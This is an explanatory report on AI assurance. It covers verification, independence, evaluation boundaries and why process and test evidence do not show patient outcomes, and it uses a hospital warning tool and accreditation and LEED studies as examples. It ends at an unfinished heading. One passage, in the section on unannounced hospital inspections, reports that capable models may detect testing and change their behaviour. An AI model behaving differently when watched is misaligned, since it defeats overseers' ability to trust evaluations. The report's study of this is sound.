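# Outcome verification and independence in AI assurance schemes

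## What AI assurance is and who takes part

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence so that someone outside the developer of an AI system can rely on a claim about that system. The claim may be modest (the software encrypts patient records) or large (patients do better where doctors use it). Hospitals, schools and insurers want more than the developer's word, because developers know far more about their products than they do and have an interest in selling them. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market. Independent third parties made up a fairly small part of that market, and the government acknowledged that the quality of the assurance being sold was unclear.

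The term "assurance" comes from two older professions, software engineering and accounting, which define it slightly differently. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a standard from two international standards bodies and an engineers' institute, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". This definition doesn't require an audience, so a developer could assure itself. In APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), from an Australian standards board for accountants, the practitioner by contrast gathers evidence to raise the confidence of intended users "other than the responsible party". AI assurance needs both grounds for confidence and an outsider who relies on them.

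Assurance also needs a claim that could turn out false. "This system is trustworthy" is too vague, because nobody could say what observation would refute it. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that some property stays within stated limits, with a stated uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Establishing such a claim takes evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. An assurance case is a document that sets out the claim, argument and evidence together so that a sceptic can check each step.

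A scheme consists of the rules, bodies and procedures under which people give assurance, pay for it and withdraw it.

### The hospital example

Suppose a company has built a tool that reads the vital signs and test results of patients on a hospital's wards and warns staff when a patient seems to be deteriorating. The staff decide how to respond to each warning. The company is the developer, and the hospital is the deployer because it uses the tool with real people.

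Among 10,000 comparable patients whom the hospital treats without the tool, 200 suffer a serious adverse event, such as a cardiac arrest. This 2% rate is the baseline. The comparator is the treatment the hospital would give if it had not bought the tool. The patients must be comparable because the rate among much healthier or much sicker patients would not show how patients treated with the tool would have fared without it. Not all 200 events are preventable, since some would happen however early a nurse arrived.

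### Seven words that people confuse

Most of the terms below have fixed meanings in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that testing laboratories and certifiers share. "Evaluation" has a looser meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses it for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it.

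| Term | What it establishes | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | One or more characteristics of the system, by a set procedure | An engineer runs the tool on last year's records and counts the deteriorating patients it flags |
| Evaluation | Any property of the system or its operator, by whatever method | Researchers study the tool's errors and how nurses respond to its warnings |
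| Audit | How far something meets requirements that someone fixed beforehand | An auditor compares the developer's records with a rule that a named engineer approves every update |
| Verification | Whether a claim about past events or results is true | A statistician checks the developer's published figure for missed cardiac arrests |
| Validation | Whether a claim about an intended future use is plausible | Clinicians examine the case for using the tool on surgical wards at night |
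| Certification | A third party's formal statement that the system meets stated requirements | A certifier issues a certificate against a standard for medical software |
| Accreditation | A third party's formal statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent | A national body examines the certifier |

The seven activities on the list involve producing evidence, weighing it or vouching for the people who weigh it. They amount to assurance when an outsider can use the result to decide whether to believe a claim. An engineer who tests the tool but shares the results with nobody has not provided assurance.

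The distinction between verification and validation matters most for deployment. A hospital deciding whether to switch the tool on needs to know how it will perform on next year's patients, but the developer's figures describe last year's. Confirming that those figures are accurate is verification in the strict sense, and it does not establish how the tool will perform next year. Writers on AI often use "verification" more broadly. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean confirming whether any specific claim, commitment or property is true. This report uses "verifier" in a similarly broad sense, to mean the person or organisation that checks the claim, whether the law calls it an auditor, an evaluator or a certifier.

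Evaluations also differ in where their criteria come from. In *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA distinguishes checking a developer's claims from judging the system by criteria independent of those claims. Checking claims has practical advantages, since it tends to give a yes or a no, and consumer protection law already has remedies for false advertising. But a developer can pass by promising very little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deploying, and verifying that claim would reveal almost nothing.

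Accreditors assess the organisations that certify AI tools. In Britain the accreditor is UKAS, the national accreditation service. The UK government concluded in September 2025 that the AI assurance market was not yet mature enough to benefit fully from accreditation. It knew of certifications for skill in AI assurance, but none from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It also considered certifying the methods that assurance firms use, such as a procedure for auditing bias. A hospital manager could easily mistake such a certificate for one about the AI system itself.

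A certificate attests only that something meets "specified requirements", which ISO/IEC defines as needs or expectations that somebody has stated. These might concern how a company runs its projects, what the system produces under test, or what happens to patients. If none of them concerns patients, the tool can earn its certificate fairly and still do patients no good. Readers of certificates tend to forget this limit. Financial auditors have long called this kind of misunderstanding the "expectations gap", meaning the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to check.

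### Who does the checking

The weight a test deserves depends on who ran it, and ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. A first-party assessment comes from the provider or from an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control, so an assessment doesn't stop being first-party just because the provider hired a well-known firm. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a hospital trying out a tool before buying it, a patients' association, or a regulator enforcing product law on the public's behalf. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

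These labels depend on the object being assessed. When the hospital examines the developer's software before purchase, it acts as a second party. Once the software is running, the hospital provides its own service, which includes the software, the nurses who answer the warnings and the rules about who gets called. If the hospital studies how well that service works, it is doing a first-party assessment. By then it has invested money and staked its reputation on the project, so an outsider has reason to want its favourable results checked, much as with the developer's.

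ISO/IEC define independence narrowly, as freedom from another's control or authority. They define impartiality separately, as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A verifier that nobody else controls may still hope for repeat business, which is one reason to treat independence as several properties that can fail separately.

### From developer to patient

In its guidance *three party relationship*, ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, names three roles in assurance: the responsible party, who answers for the subject matter; the users, who want to rely on it; and the practitioner, who examines it. AI systems pass through more parties before they reach people.

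The developer holds the training data, the version records and the results of tests before release. Sometimes there are two developers, as when a small medical software company builds its tool on a general-purpose model from a large AI laboratory. The deployer holds the evidence from use: logs, complaints, incident reports, and knowledge of what staff do when a warning appears. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that often nobody collects this evidence from use.

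NTIA wants each organization in the chain to be accountable for its own part, as in finance, where a payroll processor supplies audited reports that its clients rely on. The analogy is more helpful for records and controls than for outcomes. A good model in a good product on a well-run hospital ward may still do badly if its warnings arrive during the shift handover, and no single organization would find that fault by inspecting only its own part.

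Researchers disagree about which link in the AI supply chain deserves attention first. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, since an improvement there reaches every product built on those systems. They hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Kalkar and colleagues fear that an assurance profession organised around those developers will become very good at answering developers' questions but remain poorly equipped to help the organisations that use AI. The positions overlap, because Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments. Kalkar and colleagues have the stronger case, however, when the question is what happens to people. For example, an audit of the underlying model might remove some possible causes of cardiac arrests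 on hospital wards, but it cannot show how many occur there.

The verifier examines the evidence, runs or supervises tests and reports the results. The accreditor decides who is fit to be a verifier and what they may assess. Kalkar and colleagues observe that approval to assess AI tutors in classrooms should not extend to assessing the cyber capabilities of a company's systems. The regulator enforces the law and decides how to respond to a bad report. Several American states passed laws in 2026 on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a public authority designates or licenses to assess AI systems. Many of the supporting institutions, including bodies to certify individual evaluators and validate their methods, do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work.

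Patients are last in the chain and have the most at stake, but they seldom commission an assessment and may never read one. ICAEW, an accountancy body, says that a practitioner who cannot identify a report's readers should accept the job only if a typical reader is identifiable, because otherwise the practitioner may be unable to tell whether the criteria suit anyone. Suitable criteria depend on the reader, since a finance director might be content to learn that the warning tool shortens hospital stays, while a patient would want to know about the cardiac arrests.

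### What the verifier would have to establish

The central question, then, is this: what would entitle a verifier to say that a system's outcomes justify its deployment?

One might object that a verifier should not say whether the evidence justifies using a system. Kalkar and colleagues make it their first principle that findings are "evidence, not verdicts", and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what the findings mean for the system's use. Whether the use is justified is partly a value judgement. A statistician has no special authority to decide, for example, how many adverse events a tool must prevent to be worth its price, or how many false alarms it may raise.

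The objection is much weaker if someone with the authority to answer those questions does so beforehand. Suppose the hospital and its regulator agree on how far below 200 in 10,000 the rate of serious adverse events must fall, and what new harms and costs they would accept in exchange. A verifier can then examine the evidence and report that the tool meets that standard, that it doesn't, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The hospital still decides whether to deploy the tool, and the verifier provides the justification for one of the premises behind that decision.

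### The evaluation boundary

Suppose a verifier reaches a favourable finding about the current version of the tool in this hospital. The developer will want to quote it in a brochure, and a second hospital will read the brochure. How much may the second hospital conclude from that finding?

Every finding has an evaluation boundary, which is the system version, use, users and setting to which it applies. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the verifier document this boundary, including the software's components and connections, its permitted and excluded uses, the people who operate it and the people it affects, how authority is divided between human and machine, the input data, the safeguards under review, and whatever the verifier left out. A finding should apply to that particular service, not to the developer or the product's brand, and should not be extended to another setting, workflow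 or population without more work.

They argue for this rule but do not test it, though the hospital example shows why it is sensible. Identical software could affect patients quite differently in the second hospital. That hospital may have half as many nurses at night, so a warning that would bring someone to the bedside in the first hospital goes unanswered. Its laboratory may return blood results hours later, leaving the tool to work from stale data. The second hospital may also treat children.

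The comparator also belongs on the list, though Kalkar and colleagues do not name it. The figure of 200 events in 10,000 describes the first hospital's patients under its ordinary care. If the second hospital already has an experienced team checking the wards for deteriorating patients, fewer events remain for the tool to prevent there. A finding of benefit is always relative to a comparator, so it may not hold when the comparator changes.

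The same difficulty arises over time within a single hospital. Kalkar and colleagues want a new review whenever an updated version of an assessed language model goes into use, and they say the leading laboratories average about two months between releases. Counting rare events on a ward can easily take longer. If the rule were applied strictly to a tool built on such a model, each finding would be obsolete before the verifier had finished it.

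A boundary therefore has to separate changes that could plausibly alter the outcome from those that could not. Brundage and colleagues suggest a workable form in which each finding states its assumptions and lapses automatically when an important one fails. Automated monitoring would cover fast-moving changes, and a major release or serious incident would prompt a new review. ISO/IEC vocabulary defines surveillance as repeated assessment to keep a certificate valid, suspension as a temporary restriction of it, and withdrawal as its revocation. The certifier may not need to act if the developer changes the colour of the warning screen. But if the developer lowers the threshold so that the tool raises twice as many warnings, the nurses are working with a different tool, and the certifier should suspend the certificate for that version until someone has found out how they use it.

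The finding from the first hospital gives the second a reason to try the tool and a list of conditions to compare, but it doesn't establish how the tool will perform for the second hospital's patients. The second hospital can show that it runs the same version on similar patients with similar staffing, then check the effect of any differences on its own wards.

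## Why good process and good test results do not establish good outcomes

A verifier could study the hospital's warning tool for months without learning how any patient fared, because most of the easily available evidence is not about patient outcomes.

Process evidence consists of policies, controls and records that show how an organisation builds and manages a system. Output evidence shows what the system produces when somebody tests it, such as an answer, a score or an error rate. Outcome evidence shows what happens to people or institutions when the system is in use. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between outputs and outcomes. It counts benchmark scores, refusal rates and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as outputs, because these are properties of a system in controlled settings.

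Suppose the developer's records are in perfect order, with a named engineer approving every update and someone answering each complaint within a week. The test results are good too. When an engineer runs the tool on the records of last year's 10,000 patients, it flags 160 of the 200 who later suffered a serious adverse event. It also flags 1,440 patients who came to no harm, so nine in ten warnings are false, but the hospital expected false alarms and accepts them.

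The hospital switches the tool on. Another 10,000 similar patients arrive, of whom 200 would have had an event under ordinary care, and the tool again flags 160 of them. In 60 of these cases, a nurse had already noticed the problem. In 40, the warning comes too late for treatment to work, and in 30, no treatment would have worked. In 28, the nurse has learned that most warnings are false, so she finishes another task first and arrives too late. The tool prevents an event in the remaining 2. But the 1,440 false alarms draw nurses away from other patients, 2 of whom have events they would otherwise have avoided. The year ends with 200 events, the same number as without the tool.

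Nobody falsified anything, and the tool performed on the wards as it had in the test. But the benefit depended on what the nurses would have noticed anyway and what they did after a warning, and last year's records contained neither. Because the tool flagged 160 of these patients, the test showed that its warnings could save between zero and 160 of them, but not how many they would save. It also gave no information about the patients in the other beds.

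A poor process can also produce good outcomes. A careless company with no record of its updates might happen to sell a tool that prevents fifty events a year. That would be a poor reason to trust the company's next update, but the fifty patients would still be better off.

Most measurement of AI does not cover what happens when it is used. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which about 57% of the measures used in responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. Even that 3% may not measure outcomes, since an engineer can test a complete hospital warning service in a simulation without patients.

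### What ten governance instruments require

If laws and standards demanded outcome evidence, developers would have to produce it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues assessed ten AI governance instruments, a term that covers laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. They chose instruments from different categories and scored each as strong, partial or none on impact, measurement, assurance, lifecycle coverage, market signalling, credibility and legitimacy. The table gives four of these scores.

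| Instrument | What it is | Impact | Measurement | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessment tools | Intergovernmental guidance | Partial | Strong | Partial | None |
| OECD principles and due diligence guidance | Intergovernmental guidance | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US guidance | Partial | Strong | Partial | None |
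| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding law | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Standard for managing AI in an organisation | None | Partial | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety | Stanford benchmark for models | None | Strong | Partial | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Government assessment tool | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Professional certification | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
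| Digital Trust Label | Swiss consumer label | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Corporate toolchains | In-house software for responsible AI | Partial | Strong | None | None |

Seven of the ten instruments score "strong" on measurement, but none scores "strong" on impact. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, pass the EU's assessment for high-risk systems, follow the NIST framework and still sell a product with no measurable benefit. The researchers don't regard this as a defect in any one instrument, because most of the drafters set out to manage risk.

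The main finding is fairly secure for these ten instruments, because a careful reader can tell whether a document requires proof of benefit. The individual scores are less reliable. Eight instruments get "partial" for impact although the paper describes outcome assurance as absent, and the reasons for each score are in a separate annex. The text also promises eight dimensions, but the printed table has seven. Desk research cannot show what verifiers do in practice, since an auditor may ask searching questions under a vague standard or check only superficially under a demanding one. Nor can ten instruments chosen for variety show that no scheme anywhere requires evidence of benefit. The paper also argues for a new kind of certification, which creates some incentive to find a gap.

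### A framework for examining both

The remedy may be for the verifier to examine process and results together. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a framework they built at Carnegie Mellon University to do this. The assessor identifies who played which role in the system's life, from the executives who ordered it to the people it affects. The assessor interviews them about each stage, from the original business case to monitoring after launch, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a rubric to grade every topic twice, once for process and once for outcome, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and derives an overall rating from the grades.

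Kim and colleagues use "outcome" broadly, for anything a stage of development produces, including data, models and experimental results. Much of this is output evidence in the sense used here. But the rubric also includes a more demanding question, which is whether a system suits the organisation's work. The system gets the lowest outcome grade if the status quo is better on every relevant dimension, so an assessor has to compare the two.

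They tried the framework on two systems. One labelled business documents at a large private company, which had already retired it. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed eleven people about the two systems, and separately gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked what they thought. Most of the experts considered the framework sound, and the interviews revealed real problems. The team behind the document tool had not properly consulted the staff who were meant to use it, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who worked with the model wanted to know its downstream effects but had no way of finding out.

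So the framework can detect trouble. The pilots could not show whether a system with good grades goes on to do good, because Kim and colleagues collected no information about either system's outcomes, even in their own broad sense. They don't claim a causal link between process and outcomes, and rely on what they call the widely accepted premise that the one shapes the other. A true test of the framework's effectiveness, they write, would be a randomised study that followed organisations over time. (The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the centre that funded the work.)

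The premise is plausible, and it can be tested. Several older certification schemes have run long enough for researchers to check how the certified hospitals, buildings and websites performed.

### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, must pass an inspection. They can have a state agency do it or pay a private accreditor such as the Joint Commission, which holds more than 80% of the market. The inspectors look mostly at structures and processes, and less at whether patients do well.

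*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used 4.2 million Medicare admissions to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission to accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others. This difference was not statistically significant, because the p-value was 0.03 and the researchers had set a threshold of 0.0125 to account for making four comparisons. For six types of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Medical patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted within 30 days slightly less often (22.4% against 23.2%, a statistically significant difference), but patients rated these hospitals slightly lower, at 3.2 stars against 3.4. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall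 than those accredited by its competitors.

In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column for the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) defended accreditation, pointing out that the accredited group contained hundreds of very large hospitals and the other group contained four. Large hospitals treat the sickest patients, and billing data don't record how sick a patient was on arrival. Pellegrini added that a difference of 0.4 percentage points, applied to more than three million patients, comes to 12,000 fewer deaths.

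The first complaint has merit because, although Lam and colleagues adjusted for age, chronic illnesses and the size and type of hospital, they acknowledge that billing data lack clinical detail. The figure of 12,000 is harder to defend, since it treats the whole difference as an effect of accreditation. If the two groups are too different for a valid comparison, as Pellegrini also maintains, then the comparison can't show how many lives accreditation saved. Lam and colleagues also give a reason to expect bias in favor of accredited hospitals, which is that hospitals with more money are more likely to seek accreditation. This weakens the possible reply that the bias runs against accredited hospitals and the true benefit is even larger.

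Both sides say less about the comparison group, although it limits what the study can show. State agencies had inspected every hospital in that group, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and does not test whether inspection is better than no inspection.

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) comes closer to answering that question by comparing patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of a surprise inspection with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. Thirty-day mortality was 7.03% in inspection weeks and 7.21% in the others, a difference of 0.12 percentage points after adjustment. At major teaching hospitals, it was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in the others. Because each hospital is compared with itself, differences between large and small hospitals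 don't explain the result. Staff evidently worked differently during the inspections, and some patients lived who would otherwise have died, but mortality rose again after the inspectors left.

This is encouraging about inspection but a problem for certificates, because people also rely on them in weeks when no inspection is taking place. AI poses a similar problem. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the most capable models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. If a model does this, even an accurate test result describes only how it behaves during testing.

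The wider literature on hospitals modestly favours accreditation. Pellegrini cites a review by the Joint Commission in which 135 of 170 published analyses favoured accreditation or certification and 4 went against it. But the Joint Commission sells accreditation, and many studies measure whether staff followed recommended procedures. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (2011), by Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, several of whom worked for the Joint Commission, examined such process measures. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), identified 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a positive effect and 5 reported none. Those that linked accreditation to lower mortality came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*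 (2024) followed hospitals before and after accreditation and reported no significant overall improvement and a possible rise in deaths.

Together, these studies make it reasonable to think that accreditation sometimes helps a little. They don't justify concluding that a particular hospital will give patients better care than another because it is accredited.

### Green buildings

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite LEED, the most widely used rating system for green buildings, as a model for certifying AI. Owners collect points for energy, water, materials, indoor air and other categories, and the total determines which of four levels the building reaches. Papakonstantinou and colleagues like that non-experts can understand the result and that an owner can earn a certificate without a perfect score in any category. They don't discuss whether certified buildings use less energy, a question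 researchers have disagreed about since at least 2008.

In that year the New Buildings Institute, under contract to the body that runs LEED, reported that certified buildings used 25–30% less energy than the national average. Building owners had volunteered the data. Newsham and colleagues reanalysed the figures, matched each certified building with a similar conventional one, and found savings of 18–39%. Scofield (2009) then reanalysed 35 of their certified offices, using the same matched buildings, and reached the opposite conclusion in *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy?*

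The disagreement was over what "average" meant. The certified offices used 30% less energy per square foot if every building counts equally, but only 4% less, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, if buildings are weighted by floor area, the method that yields total energy consumed. Twelve of the 35 certified offices used more energy than their matches, and those twelve were mostly large buildings, with 68% of the floor space. There was also a dispute over whether to measure site energy, which the building's own meters record, or source energy, which also includes the losses in generating and delivering its electricity. Weighted by floor area, the saving in source energy was 3%, again indistinguishable from zero. Whether a claim about outcomes is true can therefore depend on a definition that readers of the certificate don't see.

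Better data arrived when cities began requiring owners to disclose their buildings' energy use, because owners of wasteful buildings could no longer decline to take part. *Energy and Greenhouse Gas Savings for LEED-Certified U.S. Office Buildings* (Scofield et al., 2021) examined 4,417 offices in ten cities, 551 of them certified, and found that certification was associated with modest savings. The certified offices used 11% less site energy and 7% less source energy than the others, and emitted 7% less greenhouse gas. They were newer on average, but their saving in source energy rose to 10% when compared only with newer conventional offices.

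Scofield and colleagues used each building's energy points to estimate the savings its designers had projected, then compared these estimates with meter readings. Among buildings certified as new construction, the projections explained less than 1% of the variation in measured savings, which made them nearly useless for telling one building from another. The group's total savings, however, came within 11% of the projected total. Among buildings certified under the system for existing buildings, total savings fell 81% short of the projection.

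MacNaughton and colleagues (2018) used the projections to estimate that certified buildings in six countries had avoided 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming that each building achieved its projected savings. Scofield and Cornell disputed that assumption in *A critical look at "Energy savings, emissions reductions, and health co-benefits"* (2019), and MacNaughton, Cao and Buonocore (2019) published a response. The later measurements, on which Scofield also worked, support the criticism. The estimate implied an annual saving of 22 kilograms of carbon dioxide per square metre, but the American offices saved 5.4 kilograms.

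Clay, Severnini and Sun (2021), in *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, compared 60 federal buildings, before and after certified renovations, with similar federal buildings that had no certificate. Energy use fell by 3% on average, with a plausible range from a 12% fall to a 6% rise. Buildings with higher energy scores used less energy afterwards, about 12.6% less for each standard deviation in the score, but this pattern isn't settled, because Scofield and colleagues didn't find it in the city offices they studied. Buildings with high scores for saving water tended to use more energy. To explain why certified buildings deliver less than the certificate implies, Clay and colleagues suggest that managers on a fixed budget gained points in one category at the expense of another.

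If they are right, the problem comes from letting credit in one category make up for a shortfall in another, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues recommend. The total then need not reflect performance in the category that matters to a particular reader. An AI developer could offset missing evidence of benefit with excellent documentation. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would require stronger outcome evidence for the higher levels of their certificate, which would prevent this as long as points earned elsewhere could not substitute for that evidence.

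### Who applies for a certificate

The certified hospitals and office buildings were, if anything, slightly better than the rest, but the economist Benjamin Edelman found a case where the certified group was worse. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), he studied the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about their conduct. He judged whether sites were trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested websites for hazards such as unwanted software and junk email. Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

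The seal presumably attracted sites that were already dubious. A famous retailer gains little from a seal, but a dubious site gains a great deal and can get one easily if the certifier checks little. Economists call this adverse selection. BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did appear to have some positive value. Adverse selection could also affect AI schemes that certify developers on the strength of their policies and paperwork. If a weak developer can assemble the same paperwork as a strong one, the weak developer may well apply first, because it has the most use for the certificate.

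### What process evidence is good for

None of this makes process evidence worthless, and a scheme that relied on outcome counts alone would be a bad one.

Somebody has to decide whether to switch the tool on before its first patient arrives, when this hospital has process evidence but no outcomes to count. Kim and colleagues argue that the failed document tool would have wasted fewer resources if an assessor had asked at the outset who wanted it. Waiting also loses information. In both of their pilots, the team had changed, and people struggled to answer questions about decisions made long before.

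Outcome counts can also miss rare disasters. Suppose a server fault silences every warning in the hospital for one night in ten years. Nine years of good outcome counts would not reveal it, while an engineer who asked what happens when the server restarts might find it in an afternoon. Davis and colleagues describe similar checks in aviation, which has used audits of how components work together since the 1960s and makes them compulsory for all aircraft. They also recount the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Analysts reported that the company had updated and deployed control software without adequate review, and that pilots lacked training in countering the resulting errors. A rule that requires review is therefore weaker evidence than proof that a competent person carried one out.

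Process evidence also shows who must act. If adverse events on the wards rise from 200 to 230, the count doesn't explain the increase. The developer's change log might show that an engineer raised the warning threshold in March and that a particular manager approved it, so the hospital would know whom to call and which change to reverse.

These arguments support the claim that a company has control of its product, meaning that it knows what it has released, has looked for foreseeable faults, and can trace and undo a mistake, but not the claim that patients are better off. They also justify giving bad process evidence more weight than good. If a hospital learns that nobody reviews the tool's updates, it has sufficient reason to refuse the tool, whatever last year's figures were, whereas learning that somebody does review them only removes one reason to refuse it.

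Outcome evidence also depends on process evidence. If the hospital finds that adverse events have fallen, it needs the developer's records to know whether it is still running the version of the system the finding covers.

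## How reducing harm differs from showing benefit

Even sound outcome evidence can leave a hospital unsure whether to use an AI tool, because "it reduces harm" can mean three things. The developer may mean that safeguards have lowered the harm the tool itself causes, for instance by cutting the false alarms that pull nurses away from other patients. The developer may also mean that the tool averts harm from other causes, as when a warning lets a nurse prevent a cardiac arrest, or that it gives patients something good they would otherwise lack, such as a night's sleep uninterrupted by routine checks. Only the first is harm reduction in the strict sense, and the other two are benefits.

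A developer can establish the claim about safeguards without knowing how patients would have fared if the hospital had never bought the tool. It can run the tool with safeguards on some wards and without them on similar wards, then compare the number of events. Showing benefit requires a comparison with patients who don't get the tool at all. To estimate how many cardiac arrests the tool averted, the developer has to estimate how many would have happened without it. Similarly, a patient's good sleep is a benefit of the tool only if she would have slept worse without it.

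To quote a percentage such as "80% less harm", the developer also needs a count of the harmful events that the unprotected tool caused, and causing harm is itself comparative. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a decision as harming a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Reviewers can often settle this case by case, for example by tracing a death to a false alarm that had drawn a nurse away from the bedside. But incident reviews can reveal only harm, not benefit, because a cardiac arrest that the tool prevented leaves no incident to review.

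Radiation protection has separate principles for showing benefit and reducing harm. The ICRP, an international commission that recommends limits on exposure to radiation, has a principle of "justification", under which any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm. Its principle of "optimisation" is that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and societal factors. A clinic with a well-shielded X-ray room may satisfy the second principle, but it still has no justification for taking an X-ray that wouldn't change the patient's treatment.

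AI governance has concentrated on the equivalent of optimisation. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a "floor-as-ceiling paradox", in which a company that has reduced its risks to the accepted minimum faces little pressure to show that its system does any good. They cite Saari and Mügge (2026), who argue that risk management draws attention to harms that people can clearly define, measure and mitigate. It often leaves out questions about a system's social value, who gains and loses, and whether the public benefits.

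Fourie (2025), in *Deciding how to respond*, finds the same emphasis in the preparations for the EU AI Act. Before proposing the law, the European Commission listed six policy problems. Only one concerned the risk of underusing AI, and the Commission framed it mainly as a matter of European competitiveness. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, add that the Act takes the decision to build a system as given. Their compliance toolkit starts by requiring developers to justify using AI at all.

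Legislators have good reason to leave benefit out, since people agree more readily about injuries than about what is worth having. A verifier who says that a system's outcomes justify its deployment can't leave benefit out, because that is a claim about benefit.

### Net benefit at the hospital

Net benefit is the difference between the outcomes to expect with the system and the outcomes to expect without it. Let Y₁ be the outcome with the system, Y₀ the outcome under the comparator, and u a scale of how good each outcome is. Then

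net benefit = E[u(Y₁)] − E[u(Y₀)],

where E stands for the expected value, an average that weights each possible outcome by its probability. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, apply the same formula to medical treatments and call a treatment harmful when the result is negative.

Suppose for now that only serious adverse events matter at the hospital, and that they all matter equally. The tool's net benefit is then the number of events it averts minus the number it causes. Without the tool, 200 in 10,000 patients have an event. The original tool would cause 50 more. The developer adds safeguards that cut this to 10 without affecting the useful warnings, so the tool causes 80% less harm.

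| Events per 10,000 patients | If the tool averts 6 | If the tool averts 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 200 | 200 |
| Tool without safeguards (causes 50) | 244 | 210 |
| Tool with safeguards (causes 10) | 204 | 170 |

The safeguards prevent 40 events in either case, and the developer can truthfully advertise an 80% reduction. But the tool breaks even only when it averts 10 events. If it averts 6, the hospital would do better to leave it switched off. If it averts 40, switching it off would mean that 30 more patients have an avoidable event. Further evidence about the safeguards would not help the hospital determine whether the tool averts more or fewer than 10.

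Safeguards can also reduce the harm a product causes but leave patients worse off overall. A version of the tool might cause 50 events and avert 60, leaving a total of 190. If the developer then suppresses most of the warnings, the tool might cause 10 events and avert 15, leaving a total of 195. The harm caused by the tool has again fallen by 80%, but 5 more patients have an event.

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, use invented figures to do the same count for clinicians who use AI to look for cancer in medical images. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. The clinicians find 135 of these cancers with or without the AI and miss 30 either way. Because they use the AI, they find another 25 and miss another 10. The 25 are the reason to use the AI, but an investigator who studied the AI's mistakes would learn about the 10 and could spend years trying to reduce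 them.

The result depends on what "without the system" means. In child welfare, the alternatives to software that predicts which families are at risk include more support for caseworkers, decisions made in teams and direct help for families, according to *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people. The hospital has alternatives too. If it would otherwise spend the money on night nurses who would prevent 50 of the 200 events expected under ordinary care, the tool should be compared with 150 events. With 170 events, the tool is then worse by 20, although it looked better by 30 against ordinary care, which is the comparison a developer naturally prefers.

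The tool also costs money, takes up nurses' time and stores private data, so events aren't all that matters. Analysts have tried to put all harms on one scale, such as years of healthy life or money, but *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that such scales depend on controversial value judgements. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, concedes that "good" and "harm" are subjective and vary between individuals. Even ICRP, the commission behind the justification principle, had a task group working out what "more good than harm" means in today's society, according to its *Application of the Principle of Justification* (2023). This subjectivity is a reason for verifiers not to reduce everything to one number and hide the weights, but they can still compare each outcome separately with and without the system.

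### The argument for requiring benefit

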